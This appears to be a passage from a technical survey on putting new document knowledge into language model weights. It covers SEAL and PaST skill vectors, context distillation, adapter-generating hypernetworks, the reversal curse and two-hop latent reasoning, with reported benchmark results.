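The method first fine-tunes a model on some source passages and the model's own implications of them, which gives weights θ_S. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering questions about those passages correctly without seeing them, which gives weights θ_R. The difference between the two sets of weights is the skill vector:

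v = θ_R − θ_S.

Subtracting θ_S is meant to remove the facts in the source passages and leave the ability to recall facts. For new documents, the method fine-tunes the original model on them in the ordinary way to get θ_T, then adds the vector:

θ_final = θ_T + λv,

with λ set to 1 in every experiment. The new documents need no questions and no reinforcement learning.

The SQuAD experiment used the same training data as SEAL, in two rounds of 50 passages. The second round fine-tuned the model on new passages and added the first vector before reinforcement learning began, to make the final vector less specific to any one set of facts. This seems to have worked for single passages, where two rounds of 50 gave 56.9% accuracy and one round of 100 gave 49.9%.

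| Method | One passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 58.2% | 46.4% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 59.4% | 49.2% |
| PaST, two rounds | 56.9% | 58.7% | 49.2% |

The revised SEAL paper is the source of the figures for the other methods. It confirms the 59.4% figure for GPT-4.1 and that SEAL trained all of the model's weights on the larger collections. It also gives a better estimate of how much SEAL's reinforcement learning adds when a model learns many passages together. The gain was 7.6 points with 200 passages, compared with 2.8 in the June 2025 version, but only 3.0 points with 2,067 passages.

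PaST beats SEAL by 9.9 points on single passages, but its lead almost disappears with 200 passages. On both larger collections, training on text from GPT-4.1 worked as well as PaST without any reinforcement learning. PaST's 17.2-point gain on single passages may also come partly from learning to answer in a way the judge accepts. GPT-4.1 both supplied the rewards during training and graded the test, and base models tend to lose marks by continuing to write after a correct answer. Adding the vector to the original model, without training it on any new passages, would show how much of the gain comes from learning how to answer.

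The skill carried over to longer documents. On LooGLE, whose documents average more than 21,000 tokens, a vector learned from ten documents raised accuracy on 50 others from 30.1% to 38.1%. On the first ten of those test documents, PaST reached 44.6%. Running reinforcement learning directly on each document reached 46.2% but took 91 minutes per document on eight Nvidia A100 processors. Another test measured how well the model used software tools after it had been trained on their documentation and could no longer see it. A vector learned from film-related tools raised the average success rate in 20 other categories from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved.

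*Knowledge is Not Enough* explains this transfer by comparing the weight changes from fine-tuning with those from reinforcement learning. Their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely their directions match, was close to zero in nearly every layer, whereas two separate fine-tuning runs produced clearly similar changes. This suggests that adding the vector need not overwrite the new facts. The timing still mattered. On the same ten LooGLE documents, adding the vector before fine-tuning gave 36.5%, and fine-tuning the reinforcement-trained model directly gave 30.3%, slightly worse than using no vector.

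### When reinforcement learning would be worth its cost

SEAL's kind of training makes the most sense when new documents keep arriving and the budget for each one is small. The reinforcement learning happens once, and every later document then needs less generated text and less fine-tuning. SPA nearly reached the ceiling, but it used 600,000 tokens per passage, so a million passages would take 600 billion tokens. When each passage got only one self-edit, reinforcement learning raised the score by 6.2 points even with the best prompt, and SEAL led Tang and colleagues' comparison at the smallest budgets.

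The case against reinforcement learning is stronger for someone with a fixed collection of documents and enough computing power to generate a lot of text. SEAL's training is expensive and needs a supply of questions. The resulting generator did better than prompting without reinforcement learning at first, but fell behind as the amount of text grew. The same money could pay for more text or a stronger model to write it.

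A direct test would use SEAL's rewrite prompt and compare the same generator before and after reinforcement learning, with anything from one to 3,200 samples per passage. Both versions would need the same number of tokens, tuned training settings and the same grading. A further comparison should let the untrained generator use as much extra computing time as reinforcement learning took to produce more text. If the trained generator's lead disappeared as the amount of text grew, its benefit would be that it needs less text. If it kept a lead, reinforcement learning would be adding something that more text doesn't. If it fell behind, as it did with the implications prompt, measuring repetition before and after training would help to show whether less varied output was the reason.

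The test should also include a generator rewarded for how much each new text improves a model already trained on the earlier ones. If its results kept improving as it produced more text, the problem would be that SEAL scores each self-edit alone, not reinforcement learning itself.

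## Can a model that sees the document teach one that does not?

Most models answer questions about a document much better with it in the prompt than without it, and context distillation uses that difference for training. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the document and a question in its prompt. Another copy, the student, has only the question, and training adjusts the student's weights until its predictions resemble the teacher's. Both copies can start from the same weights, so the method doesn't need a stronger model as the teacher.

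According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026), researchers used context distillation in 2021 and 2022 to make models follow a fixed set of principles or instructions without reading them each time. A 2023 method extended it to new facts.

### Matching probabilities instead of words

Suppose the teacher is answering a question about a document and has written part of the answer. It gives each possible next token v a probability p_T(v). The student sees the question and the partial answer, but not the document, and gives the same token a probability p_S(v). The loss at that position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

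KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σᵥ p_T(v) log(p_T(v) / p_S(v)).

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Training averages it over all positions in the answer and changes only the student.

Suppose someone asks how the bridge in the Calder Bridge passage lost its eastern span, and the answer so far is "It collapsed in a". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only three tokens can come next.

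| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the full distribution | Push from the single word "flood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flood | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| storm | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| fire | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The loss is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.20) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.50), or about 0.89. A model calculates its probabilities from a score for each token. A training step on this loss moves each score in proportion to p_T − p_S, shown in the fourth column. The last column shows what happens if the teacher instead writes "flood" and the student trains on that word with the ordinary next-token loss.

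Training on the single word "flood" treats the other two words as equally wrong. The full distribution also shows that "storm" is three times as plausible as "fire", so it pushes "storm" down only a little. Sampling also adds noise, because one time in five the teacher would write "storm" or "fire" and the student would train on that word. Averaged over many samples, the pushes equal those in the fourth column, which the full distribution gives at once. Several passes over one fixed sample would instead make the student increasingly certain of whichever word the teacher happened to write.

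Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, compared distribution matching with the next-token loss in a system that learns to turn documents into adapters. Halfway through training, the version that matched distributions reached 81.9% of the score the model got with the SQuAD passage in its prompt, and the version that used the next-token loss reached 76.3%. To save space, they stored probabilities for only the 16 most likely tokens at each position.

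### Distilling a document without questions

Context distillation usually needs questions for the teacher to answer, but DiSC (Distillation via Split Contexts), proposed by Padmanabhan and colleagues, does not. It picks several sentences from a document. Both models predict each sentence token by token, but only the teacher is given the text that comes before the sentence. The loss moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Neither model has to generate text, and one pass through each is enough to process all the chosen sentences.

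Because only the teacher sees the earlier text, DiSC avoids the "contextual shadowing" that Park and colleagues described.

But DiSC teaches a fact only if it helps to predict a later sentence. In the bridge passage, the teacher is no better than the student at predicting the name "Ines Moran" when it first appears. The next sentence, about the flood, doesn't mention her, so the student would learn almost nothing about who engineered the bridge. It would also learn little from the last sentence, because nothing follows it. The problem is probably smaller in news articles, which keep returning to the same people and events.

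Padmanabhan and colleagues trained four instruct models on 5,000 invented news stories that contradict older facts. They tested them on 500 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options include the outdated answers. To compare methods fairly, they varied the learning rate and kept the most accurate version that had lost at most about five points on tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding.

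| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on the stories | 2023 context distillation | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.5% | 36.3% | 32.1% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 33.9% | 35.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 32.6% | 28.3% | 37.4% |

DiSC also scored highest with all four models on a set of biomedical articles, but that test has just 209 questions, and with some models it led by only two or three.

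Without the limit on lost skills, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on its own paraphrases of the stories gave 42.9%, close to DiSC, but lowered its instruction-following score by 17 points. For Llama, the same method reached only 37.4%. DiSC suits someone who wants to update an instruct model with little compute and keep its other abilities. But it still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and the experiments didn't include methods such as EntiGraph or Active Reading, which generate far more text.

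### Training on the student's own answers

In DiSC, the student learns to continue text from the document. At test time it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can put it in a situation that no training example covered. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) address this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the student writes the answer during training. The teacher then gives probabilities for each position in that answer, and the loss moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

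Their teacher's prompt contains the question and a worked answer as well as the article, followed by a request to respond in its own words. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's recent weights. A frozen copy of the original model made a weaker teacher because it didn't improve as the student did, and using the student's current weights made training unstable.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5 7B on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles, and a smaller version of GPT-5 graded the model's answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to get every detail right. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the articles without referring to them.

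| Training | Strict accuracy | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Articles, next-token loss | 9% | 7% |
| Question-answer pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| None, but with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

When the teacher saw only the article, without the worked answer, self-distillation's strict accuracy fell to 75%, below that of ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs. It was lower still when the teacher saw only the answer. The result near the ceiling therefore depends on having good answers as well as the documents, and here a much stronger model supplied those answers.

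The comparison with fine-tuning also changes two things at once, since the student both learns from a teacher and writes its own training text. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these by comparing training on the student's own answers with training on text from the same teacher. The student's answers worked better, but the task was about using software tools. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on the disaster articles with a different model. Training on the student's answers again gave higher final accuracy, but training on the teacher's answers reached 78% with about a fifth as many training tokens.

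Self-distillation fine-tuning takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student generates an answer for every example. Its results also depend on how well the model uses its prompt. On chemistry questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points higher with 7 billion weights and seven points higher with 14 billion. The student can also pick up the teacher's habits, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text..." when it has no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens.

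Talaei and colleagues found that much of the training computation goes to tokens that teach the student little. Once the student has written a vague opening, the teacher can only continue it sensibly, so the two models mostly agree on the rest. Their method lets the student write until the two models' probabilities for the next token differ by more than a set threshold. The teacher then writes that one token, and the student continues if the models agree again. If the question is about a company's marketing team, the teacher might turn the answer towards the team's leaders when the student was about to describe marketing in general. On three tasks, the method used 38% to 69% fewer training tokens than self-distillation fine-tuning. Accuracy was 1.4 points lower on one task and about equal on the other two.

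### Training the teacher and the student separately

A teacher that answers well isn't necessarily one whose answers teach well. SEAL trains a model to write useful material, and PaST trains a model to use what it has absorbed. Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RoDeL*, train both abilities, each in its own LoRA adapter on a frozen model. The model is Qwen3.5 4B, and a document goes through four steps:

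1. Another model reads the document and writes questions about it, from about 19 for a SQuAD paragraph to more than 1,100 for a long series of conversations.
2. The teacher, which is the frozen model with a writing adapter, answers them with the document in its prompt.
3. The program trains a new memory adapter on those answers, without the document.
4. The student, which is the frozen model with the memory adapter and a reading adapter, answers a test question without the document.

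RoDeL improves the writing and reading adapters with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Zweiger and colleagues had found unstable in SEAL. The student's reward for each answer depends on its token F1. The teacher writes four sets of answers for the same document, RoDeL trains a memory adapter on each set, and the student's score with that adapter becomes the teacher's reward. This resembles SEAL's two loops, but in RoDeL learning to write doesn't change the weights used for reading. The memory adapter learns from the teacher's words with the next-token loss, so it doesn't get the extra information in the teacher's full distribution.

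Yan and colleagues trained on only 270 documents, with one question per document. One version of their method alternates between updating the student and the teacher, and the other updates both at every step. The table shows average F1 on two tests with documents like those in training and on eight, including SQuAD, with other kinds of documents.

| Method | Similar documents | Other documents | SQuAD |
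|---|---|---|---|
| No document and no memory adapter | 7.0 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| Memory adapter only, neither role trained | 23.4 | 30.1 | 53.6 |
| SEAL-style | 33.2 | 44.3 | 70.0 |
| PaST-style | 34.6 | 41.4 | 63.8 |
| RoDeL, alternating | 38.0 | 47.6 | 71.6 |
| RoDeL, simultaneous | 44.2 | 47.8 | 72.4 |
| Untrained model with the document in its prompt | 46.7 | 42.5 | 73.6 |

On other kinds of documents, RoDeL appears to beat the ceiling, probably because the ceiling is too low. The model had 1,024 tokens to reason and answer, and many responses seem to have reached that limit before finishing. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, having the document in the prompt did not raise the score (47.6, against 48.2 without it), which is hard to explain without the token limit.

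The same limit affects the gains. In training, the student received a reward of −2 for an unfinished response. Early in the simultaneous version, the average reward was −0.86, and since F1 can't be negative, at least 43% of the responses must have been unfinished or empty. By the last round, the average was 0.40. Some of the improvement over an untrained student must therefore come from learning to finish in time. The SEAL-style and PaST-style models trained with the same penalty, so the comparison with them is fairer.

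These two baselines are simplified versions of the published methods, though. The SEAL-style model learns with GRPO instead of fine-tuning on its best self-edits, and the PaST-style model gets one question per document instead of about ten. Yan and colleagues also report each method at the checkpoint with the best test score, which inflates all the scores.

Results with Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, are easier to interpret because putting the document in the prompt raised the average on the eight other tests from 17.7 to 61.1. An untrained teacher and student closed 32% of that gap, and the better version of RoDeL closed 53%. RoDeL's advantage over SEAL was less consistent. The SEAL-style model scored 25.6 on the tests with similar documents, between RoDeL's two versions, and beat both versions by at least six points on the long conversations.

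With Qwen3.5, training only the student produced more than half of RoDeL's improvement on both groups of tests and took 2.5 hours on eight processors instead of about 36. The SEAL-style model took 66 hours. Training alongside a student also helped the teacher. When Yan and colleagues removed the reading adapter and let the original model answer, the teacher from the alternating version still produced better memory adapters than one trained alone, by four to nine points on other kinds of documents.

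Even after this training, each new document needs its own memory adapter. Making one took six to eight seconds for a SQuAD paragraph, about 35 seconds on average and more than ten minutes for the long conversations, not counting the time to write the questions.

### An adapter in a single pass

This work can be done in advance with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, here a LoRA adapter. Developers train the hypernetwork on many documents. It can then read a new document and produce an adapter in a single forward pass, without calculating a loss or updating any weights.

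Doc-to-LoRA trains its hypernetwork, H, by context distillation. For a document d, a question q and an answer y, it minimises the average of

KL(p_θ(y | d, q) ‖ p_θ′(y | q)), where θ′ = θ + H(d).

The teacher and the student share the frozen weights θ. The teacher also has the document, and the student has the adapter H(d) instead. Training changes only the hypernetwork's 309 million weights. Since the same hypernetwork produces an adapter for every document, it has to learn a general way of converting text into weights.

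Charakorn and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B as the model to be updated. It first reads the document, and the hypernetwork takes the activations from each of its layers. Eight learned queries gather information from all the tokens and produce eight vectors, however long the document is. Each vector becomes one row of A and one column of B in the LoRA formula, so the adapter always has rank 8. The training data had about 3.2 million passages, mostly from educational web pages. A larger model wrote ten questions for each web passage, and Gemma 2 2B answered them with the passage in its prompt.

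One experiment compared the hypernetwork with training a separate adapter on each of 100 SQuAD passages. Each score is a fraction of the model's score with the passage in its prompt.

| Method | Share of the score with the passage | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 8.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 |
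| Distillation on 50 generated questions | 60.1% | 312 |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 |

The top row serves only as a reference, because nobody knows the test question in advance. Ordinary distillation was still improving at 100 questions, and Charakorn and colleagues expect it to outperform Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands. Doc-to-LoRA is faster, but its advantage depends on the implementation. Yan and colleagues trained an adapter on about 19 questions per SQuAD paragraph in under ten seconds, although they had already generated the questions and had more processors.

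A share of the ceiling also includes answers the model already knew. On a larger SQuAD sample, the model's answers contained 18.5% of the words in the reference answers when it had no passage, 74.0% when it used an adapter generated by Doc-to-LoRA, and 88.6% when the passage was in the prompt. The adapter therefore closed 79% of the gap between the first and last scores. Doc-to-LoRA's training data included other SQuAD passages, but a version trained only on web pages did slightly better on SQuAD.

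*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a hypernetwork for a larger model, Qwen3 8B, mostly from the model itself. It appends 148 extra tokens to the document, and the model, with an adapter trained for this purpose, gathers the document's content into them. At each layer, these positions hold enough numbers to fill that layer's rank-8 adapter. A small four-layer network exchanges information among the positions and among the layers, and a program then splits the result into the matrices A and B. In SHINE, unlike in Doc-to-LoRA, the adapter for an early layer can use information from later layers.

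SHINE does not use a teacher. In the first stage, on 6 billion tokens of text, a hypernetwork turned each passage into an adapter, and the model had to reproduce the passage using only that adapter. In about half of the cases, the hypernetwork did not see the last 10% to 30% of the passage, but the model still had to reproduce the whole passage. The second stage used questions with reference answers and the next-token loss.

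On web passages with 15 questions each, SHINE scored an F1 of 55.6, compared with 23.2 without the passage and 69.4 with it in the prompt. SHINE made an adapter in 0.3 seconds, while fine-tuning one of the same rank on five generated conversations about each passage took 29 seconds and scored 33.0. Answering took 11.0 seconds without the passage in the prompt and 14.2 seconds with it, so the adapter saved time from the first conversation.

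Liu and colleagues also compare SHINE's 63.6 on SQuAD with SEAL's 58.2 and the 58.9 of a version of PaST. The comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. SHINE makes a new adapter for every passage, while the other two scores each come from a single model trained on 200 passages together. The base models also differ, and SHINE's score is an average F1, while SEAL's is the percentage of answers GPT-4.1 graded as correct.

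### Long documents and many adapters

A rank-8 adapter has a fixed size, so a longer document has to fit into the same number of parameters. Liu and colleagues tested longer documents by adding irrelevant passages to the SQuAD ones. They had trained SHINE on documents of up to 1,150 tokens.

| Test | No document | SHINE | Document in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, original passage | 22.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
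| SQuAD, about 500 tokens | 22.0 | 53.4 | 85.9 |
| SQuAD, about 1,000 tokens | 22.0 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| SQuAD, about 2,000 tokens | 22.0 | 37.5 | 84.9 |
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

The share of the gap that SHINE closed fell from 64% to 25% as the text grew, while the score of the model with the text in its prompt barely changed. Most of the decline came before the text exceeded the maximum length used in training, so unfamiliar length isn't the only cause. SHINE scored above the ceiling on 2WikiMultihopQA, probably because its training included questions from that dataset and the model in the last column had no such training.

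Both hypernetworks can split a long document into chunks. Doc-to-LoRA makes an adapter for each chunk separately and joins them along the rank dimension, so that K chunks give an adapter of rank 8K. This is the same as adding up their effects:

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + ... + B_K A_K.

The sum includes every chunk's contribution, but no step relates a fact in one chunk to a fact in another. When tested on a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text, Doc-to-LoRA recalled the number almost perfectly in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, the longest of which had five times as many chunks as it had seen in training. This test was easy because every document contained the same kind of fact and the question was always the same, so the hypernetwork could learn to store only the number.

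Real documents were harder for Doc-to-LoRA. Charakorn and colleagues tested it on three datasets with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, after training it on examples of at most 2,344 tokens. It reached about 85% of the ceiling score on 2WikiMultihopQA but only about half on the other two, one of which has questions about research papers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it took 0.2 seconds and 11.5 gigabytes of memory per document, or 0.55 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes when it produced the adapter one layer at a time. Distillation on 25 generated questions took almost eight minutes and 60 gigabytes, and scored lower.

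A recurrent version of SHINE uses each chunk of a text to adjust how it processes the next. After further training on texts of up to 18,000 tokens, it closed 16% to 34% of the gap on five sets of questions about long documents. It closed 85% on a set of meeting summaries, which suggests that the adapters preserve the gist of a long text better than its details.

A generated adapter can also make the model worse at answering questions unrelated to the document. Charakorn and colleagues made adapters from an unrelated book chapter, or from a single sentence telling the model that it was a useful assistant, and then asked SQuAD questions. The model's score fell from 0.20 to 0.10 with the sentence adapter and from 0.18 to 0.13 with the chapter adapter. Adapters trained by ordinary distillation caused no such drop. The hypernetwork was trained only on questions about the document it had just read,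 so it may have learned to make adapters that cause the model to treat every question as if it were about that document. Adding unrelated questions to its training might correct this.

Someone with thousands of documents can't simply add all their adapters together if each one interferes with questions about the others. Yan and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing one adapter per question. A search program found the document in the test that best matched the question and loaded its memory adapter. For the simultaneous version of RoDeL, the average on other kinds of documents fell from 47.8 to 44.4. Most of the loss came from the research papers, where the search found the right paper for only 32% of the questions.

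## Can the model reason with what it has absorbed, or only repeat it?

A closed-book question can stay close to the document's wording or ask for something the document only implies. Suppose a model trains on one document containing the sentence "Ines Moran designed the Calder Bridge" and another containing "The Calder Bridge crosses the River Tam". Suppose also that older text in its training data named a different engineer, Tomas Reyl, as the designer. Four questions then test how far the model can use the new fact, roughly from easiest to hardest.

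| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The fact reworded | Which bridge was Ines Moran's work? | The Calder Bridge |
| The fact reversed | Who designed the Calder Bridge? | Ines Moran |
| The fact combined with another | Which river does Ines Moran's bridge cross? | The River Tam |
| A consequence that should change | Which bridges did Tomas Reyl design? | A list without the Calder Bridge |

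A capable model can easily do all four with the documents in its prompt, but a model that has to answer from its weights may manage only the first.

### Asking for the fact backwards

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had GPT-4 invent celebrities with one-line descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Thirty facts always put the name first, and another 30 always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then asked it for the description given the name and for the name given the description.

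| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one, so the scoring hadn't missed a faint memory. The training data also included a third group of facts stated in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed, but neither this nor a much larger dataset helped.

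The researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This comparison is less controlled, because GPT-4 supplied the pairs and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in its training data.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the next-token loss on that sentence does not train the model to predict A after B, which the reversed question requires. Early remedies therefore changed what the model had to predict. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on every text twice, once with its words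 in reverse order but its names left intact.

Newer models still have the problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B with the ordinary loss, and it scored close to 0% on reversed questions, although the training data gave many other facts in both directions. They then tried masked fine-tuning, which shows the model a sentence with a blank, followed by the complete sentence, and counts the loss only on the complete one. For the bridge, the model would read "(blank) designed the Calder Bridge" and then produce "Ines Moran designed the Calder Bridge". This raised accuracy to 45.0% on the invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense creatures.

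When Coda-Forno and colleagues never blanked out the first name, reversed accuracy fell to 0% on every dataset where they could run the test. Masked fine-tuning therefore seems to work by making the model practise the reversed prediction. The model's internal activations support this explanation, because those for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately, though they tested only for linear relationships between them.

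Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a different result by adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data that contained facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". A model with 1 billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions, compared with almost none before, even though it was not trained on any reversed facts.

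They explain this with a one-layer network whose answers depend on a matrix W. A two-by-two version gives the idea:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | 1 | x |
| Output: Bob | 1 | 1 |

The forward fact fills the lower left entry and the two identity statements fill the diagonal. No training example fixes x, the entry for the reversed fact. But gradient descent on this network favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. That sum is about 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so the network learns the reversed link. Without the identity statements, minimising the norm does not favour Alice over anyone else.

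The proof assumes that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which a real model does only approximately. Some identity statements also nearly state the answer. For example, the paper's "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" gives the inverse relation without naming Bob.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Comparing learning from a prompt with learning by fine-tuning requires giving the model the same information both ways. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put whole training sets in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt, or an eighth of the documents when the set was very large. They also fine-tuned the model on the same sets and compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers.

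Their largest dataset copies the structure of real knowledge about 110 kinds of animals and objects but replaces the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. Dogs become "gruds", mammals become "abmes" and warm-blooded becomes "rony". The 2,200 training documents might include the facts that gruds are a type of abmes and that abmes are rony. The tests check whether the model knows that abmes include gruds, which requires reversing a fact, and that gruds are rony, which requires combining two. In the hardest test, the documents give only one fact about a category, the larger category it belongs to, and the model has to infer the rest.

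| Test | Prompt compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, reversed | Prompt nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| Separate syllogisms | Prompt much better, fine-tuning above chance |
| Animals and objects, reworded | Prompt somewhat better |
| Animals and objects, reversed or combined | Prompt clearly better, fine-tuning above chance on reversals |
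| Animals and objects, one fact per category | Hardly any difference, and both weak |

The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among the four names in each question. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description, because it had learned which names were likely answers.

Fine-tuning did better on reversals about animals and objects, probably because other statements supported the same conclusion. A model trained on "eagles have wings" may link eagles to birds without reversing "birds include eagles". Lampinen and colleagues call this an associative route and note that it may not be logical reasoning. This route also explains some correct syllogisms, since "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" make "All X include Z" sound likely.

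With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, ordinary fine-tuning did better than prompting on some tests, including the combined facts. In a separate experiment, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting was better when there were few examples, but its accuracy hardly changed with more examples, while fine-tuning kept improving.

Lampinen and colleagues then prompted a language model to write additional fine-tuning data. They gave it one sentence at a time and asked for rewordings and reversals. They also gave it the whole training set and asked what each document implied in combination with the others. A model fine-tuned on the originals plus this text was about as accurate on the celebrity tests as a model given the documents in its prompt, and more accurate on the nonsense comparisons and syllogisms. It was also more accurate on many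 of the tests about animals and objects. Drawing inferences across the whole set generally helped more than working on single sentences or documents.

The added text often helped more when each sentence was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that splitting the text this way avoids something like the contextual shadowing Park and colleagues described.

Fine-tuning on generated text closes the gap mainly by moving the reasoning to the stage where the text is generated. The prompt for single sentences includes a worked example of a reversed comparison, so the generated text must often contain the statement needed to answer the test question. The fine-tuned model can then recall a conclusion that a model drew while generating the text. The result shows that this is an effective way to get conclusions into the weights, but it is little evidence of whether fine-tuning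 makes a model better at drawing them. The comparison also covers only two models from one family. Invented words made it harder for the model to use its prompt, so the prompt's advantage over plain fine-tuning could be larger with ordinary names.

### Joining two facts without writing anything down

A question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" takes two steps, or hops. The model has to recall the spouse, Hay, and then Hay's birthplace, a city called Showing. It can write out the steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, or answer immediately.

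Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 such chains. For 450, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the two single facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and asked them the two-hop questions about those 243 chains.

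All four models recalled the single facts well and answered most of the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama's loss on the right city was also about the same as on a city taken from another question, so it showed no partial knowledge of the answer either.

One possible reason is that a model's layers run in a fixed order. To answer without written steps, the model has to identify Hay in an early layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. If it stores the birthplace only in early layers, those layers have already run by the time it identifies Hay. But if facts were spread evenly across layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the earlier layers on marriages and only the later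 ones on birthplaces, but accuracy without written steps stayed at chance.

They think the difficulty arises because the middle entity has two roles. When the model learns "Russ's spouse is Hay", it learns to produce an internal representation that makes the word "Hay" likely as output. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", it starts from the word "Hay" as input. Nothing in training makes the two representations interchangeable. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model prints "Hay" and then reads it back as input.

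Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a closely related mismatch in a small network they trained from scratch on a large set of single facts and on two-hop questions that used only some of those facts. The network later answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in the training questions. When only the second fact had appeared in them, accuracy eventually improved. When the second fact had been learned only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

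On two-hop questions, the network had usually identified the middle entity by the fifth of its eight layers, but the upper layers then had trouble looking up the second fact. On a single-fact question, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to convert it into an output word and never learn to look up the fact themselves. To check this, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicted the last layer's activations from the fifth layer's. It worked almost perfectly on single facts and much less well on two-hop questions, which require the upper layers to do more than convert.

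Two changes improved the failing cases. The first was to train the upper layers on the single facts again, with each entity presented as an internal representation instead of a word. The second was to use a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice. The second pass uses the same weights that stored the facts, so it can look them up whichever layer holds them.

This account may also explain the success that surprised Balesni and colleagues. They taught Llama invented facts linking fictional people to real things, such as someone's favourite programming language being Scala, and then asked who created that language. Llama knew the real fact about 65% of the time when asked directly, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly with no written steps, so it joined the two facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it knew both. Scala probably appeared in the middle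 of many chains during pretraining, whereas Hay appeared in only two kinds of sentence during fine-tuning.

In a second, more limited exception, Llama answered some two-hop questions immediately when both invented facts were in the same training document. But the city came after Russ's name in the text, so the model could have learned a direct link between them.

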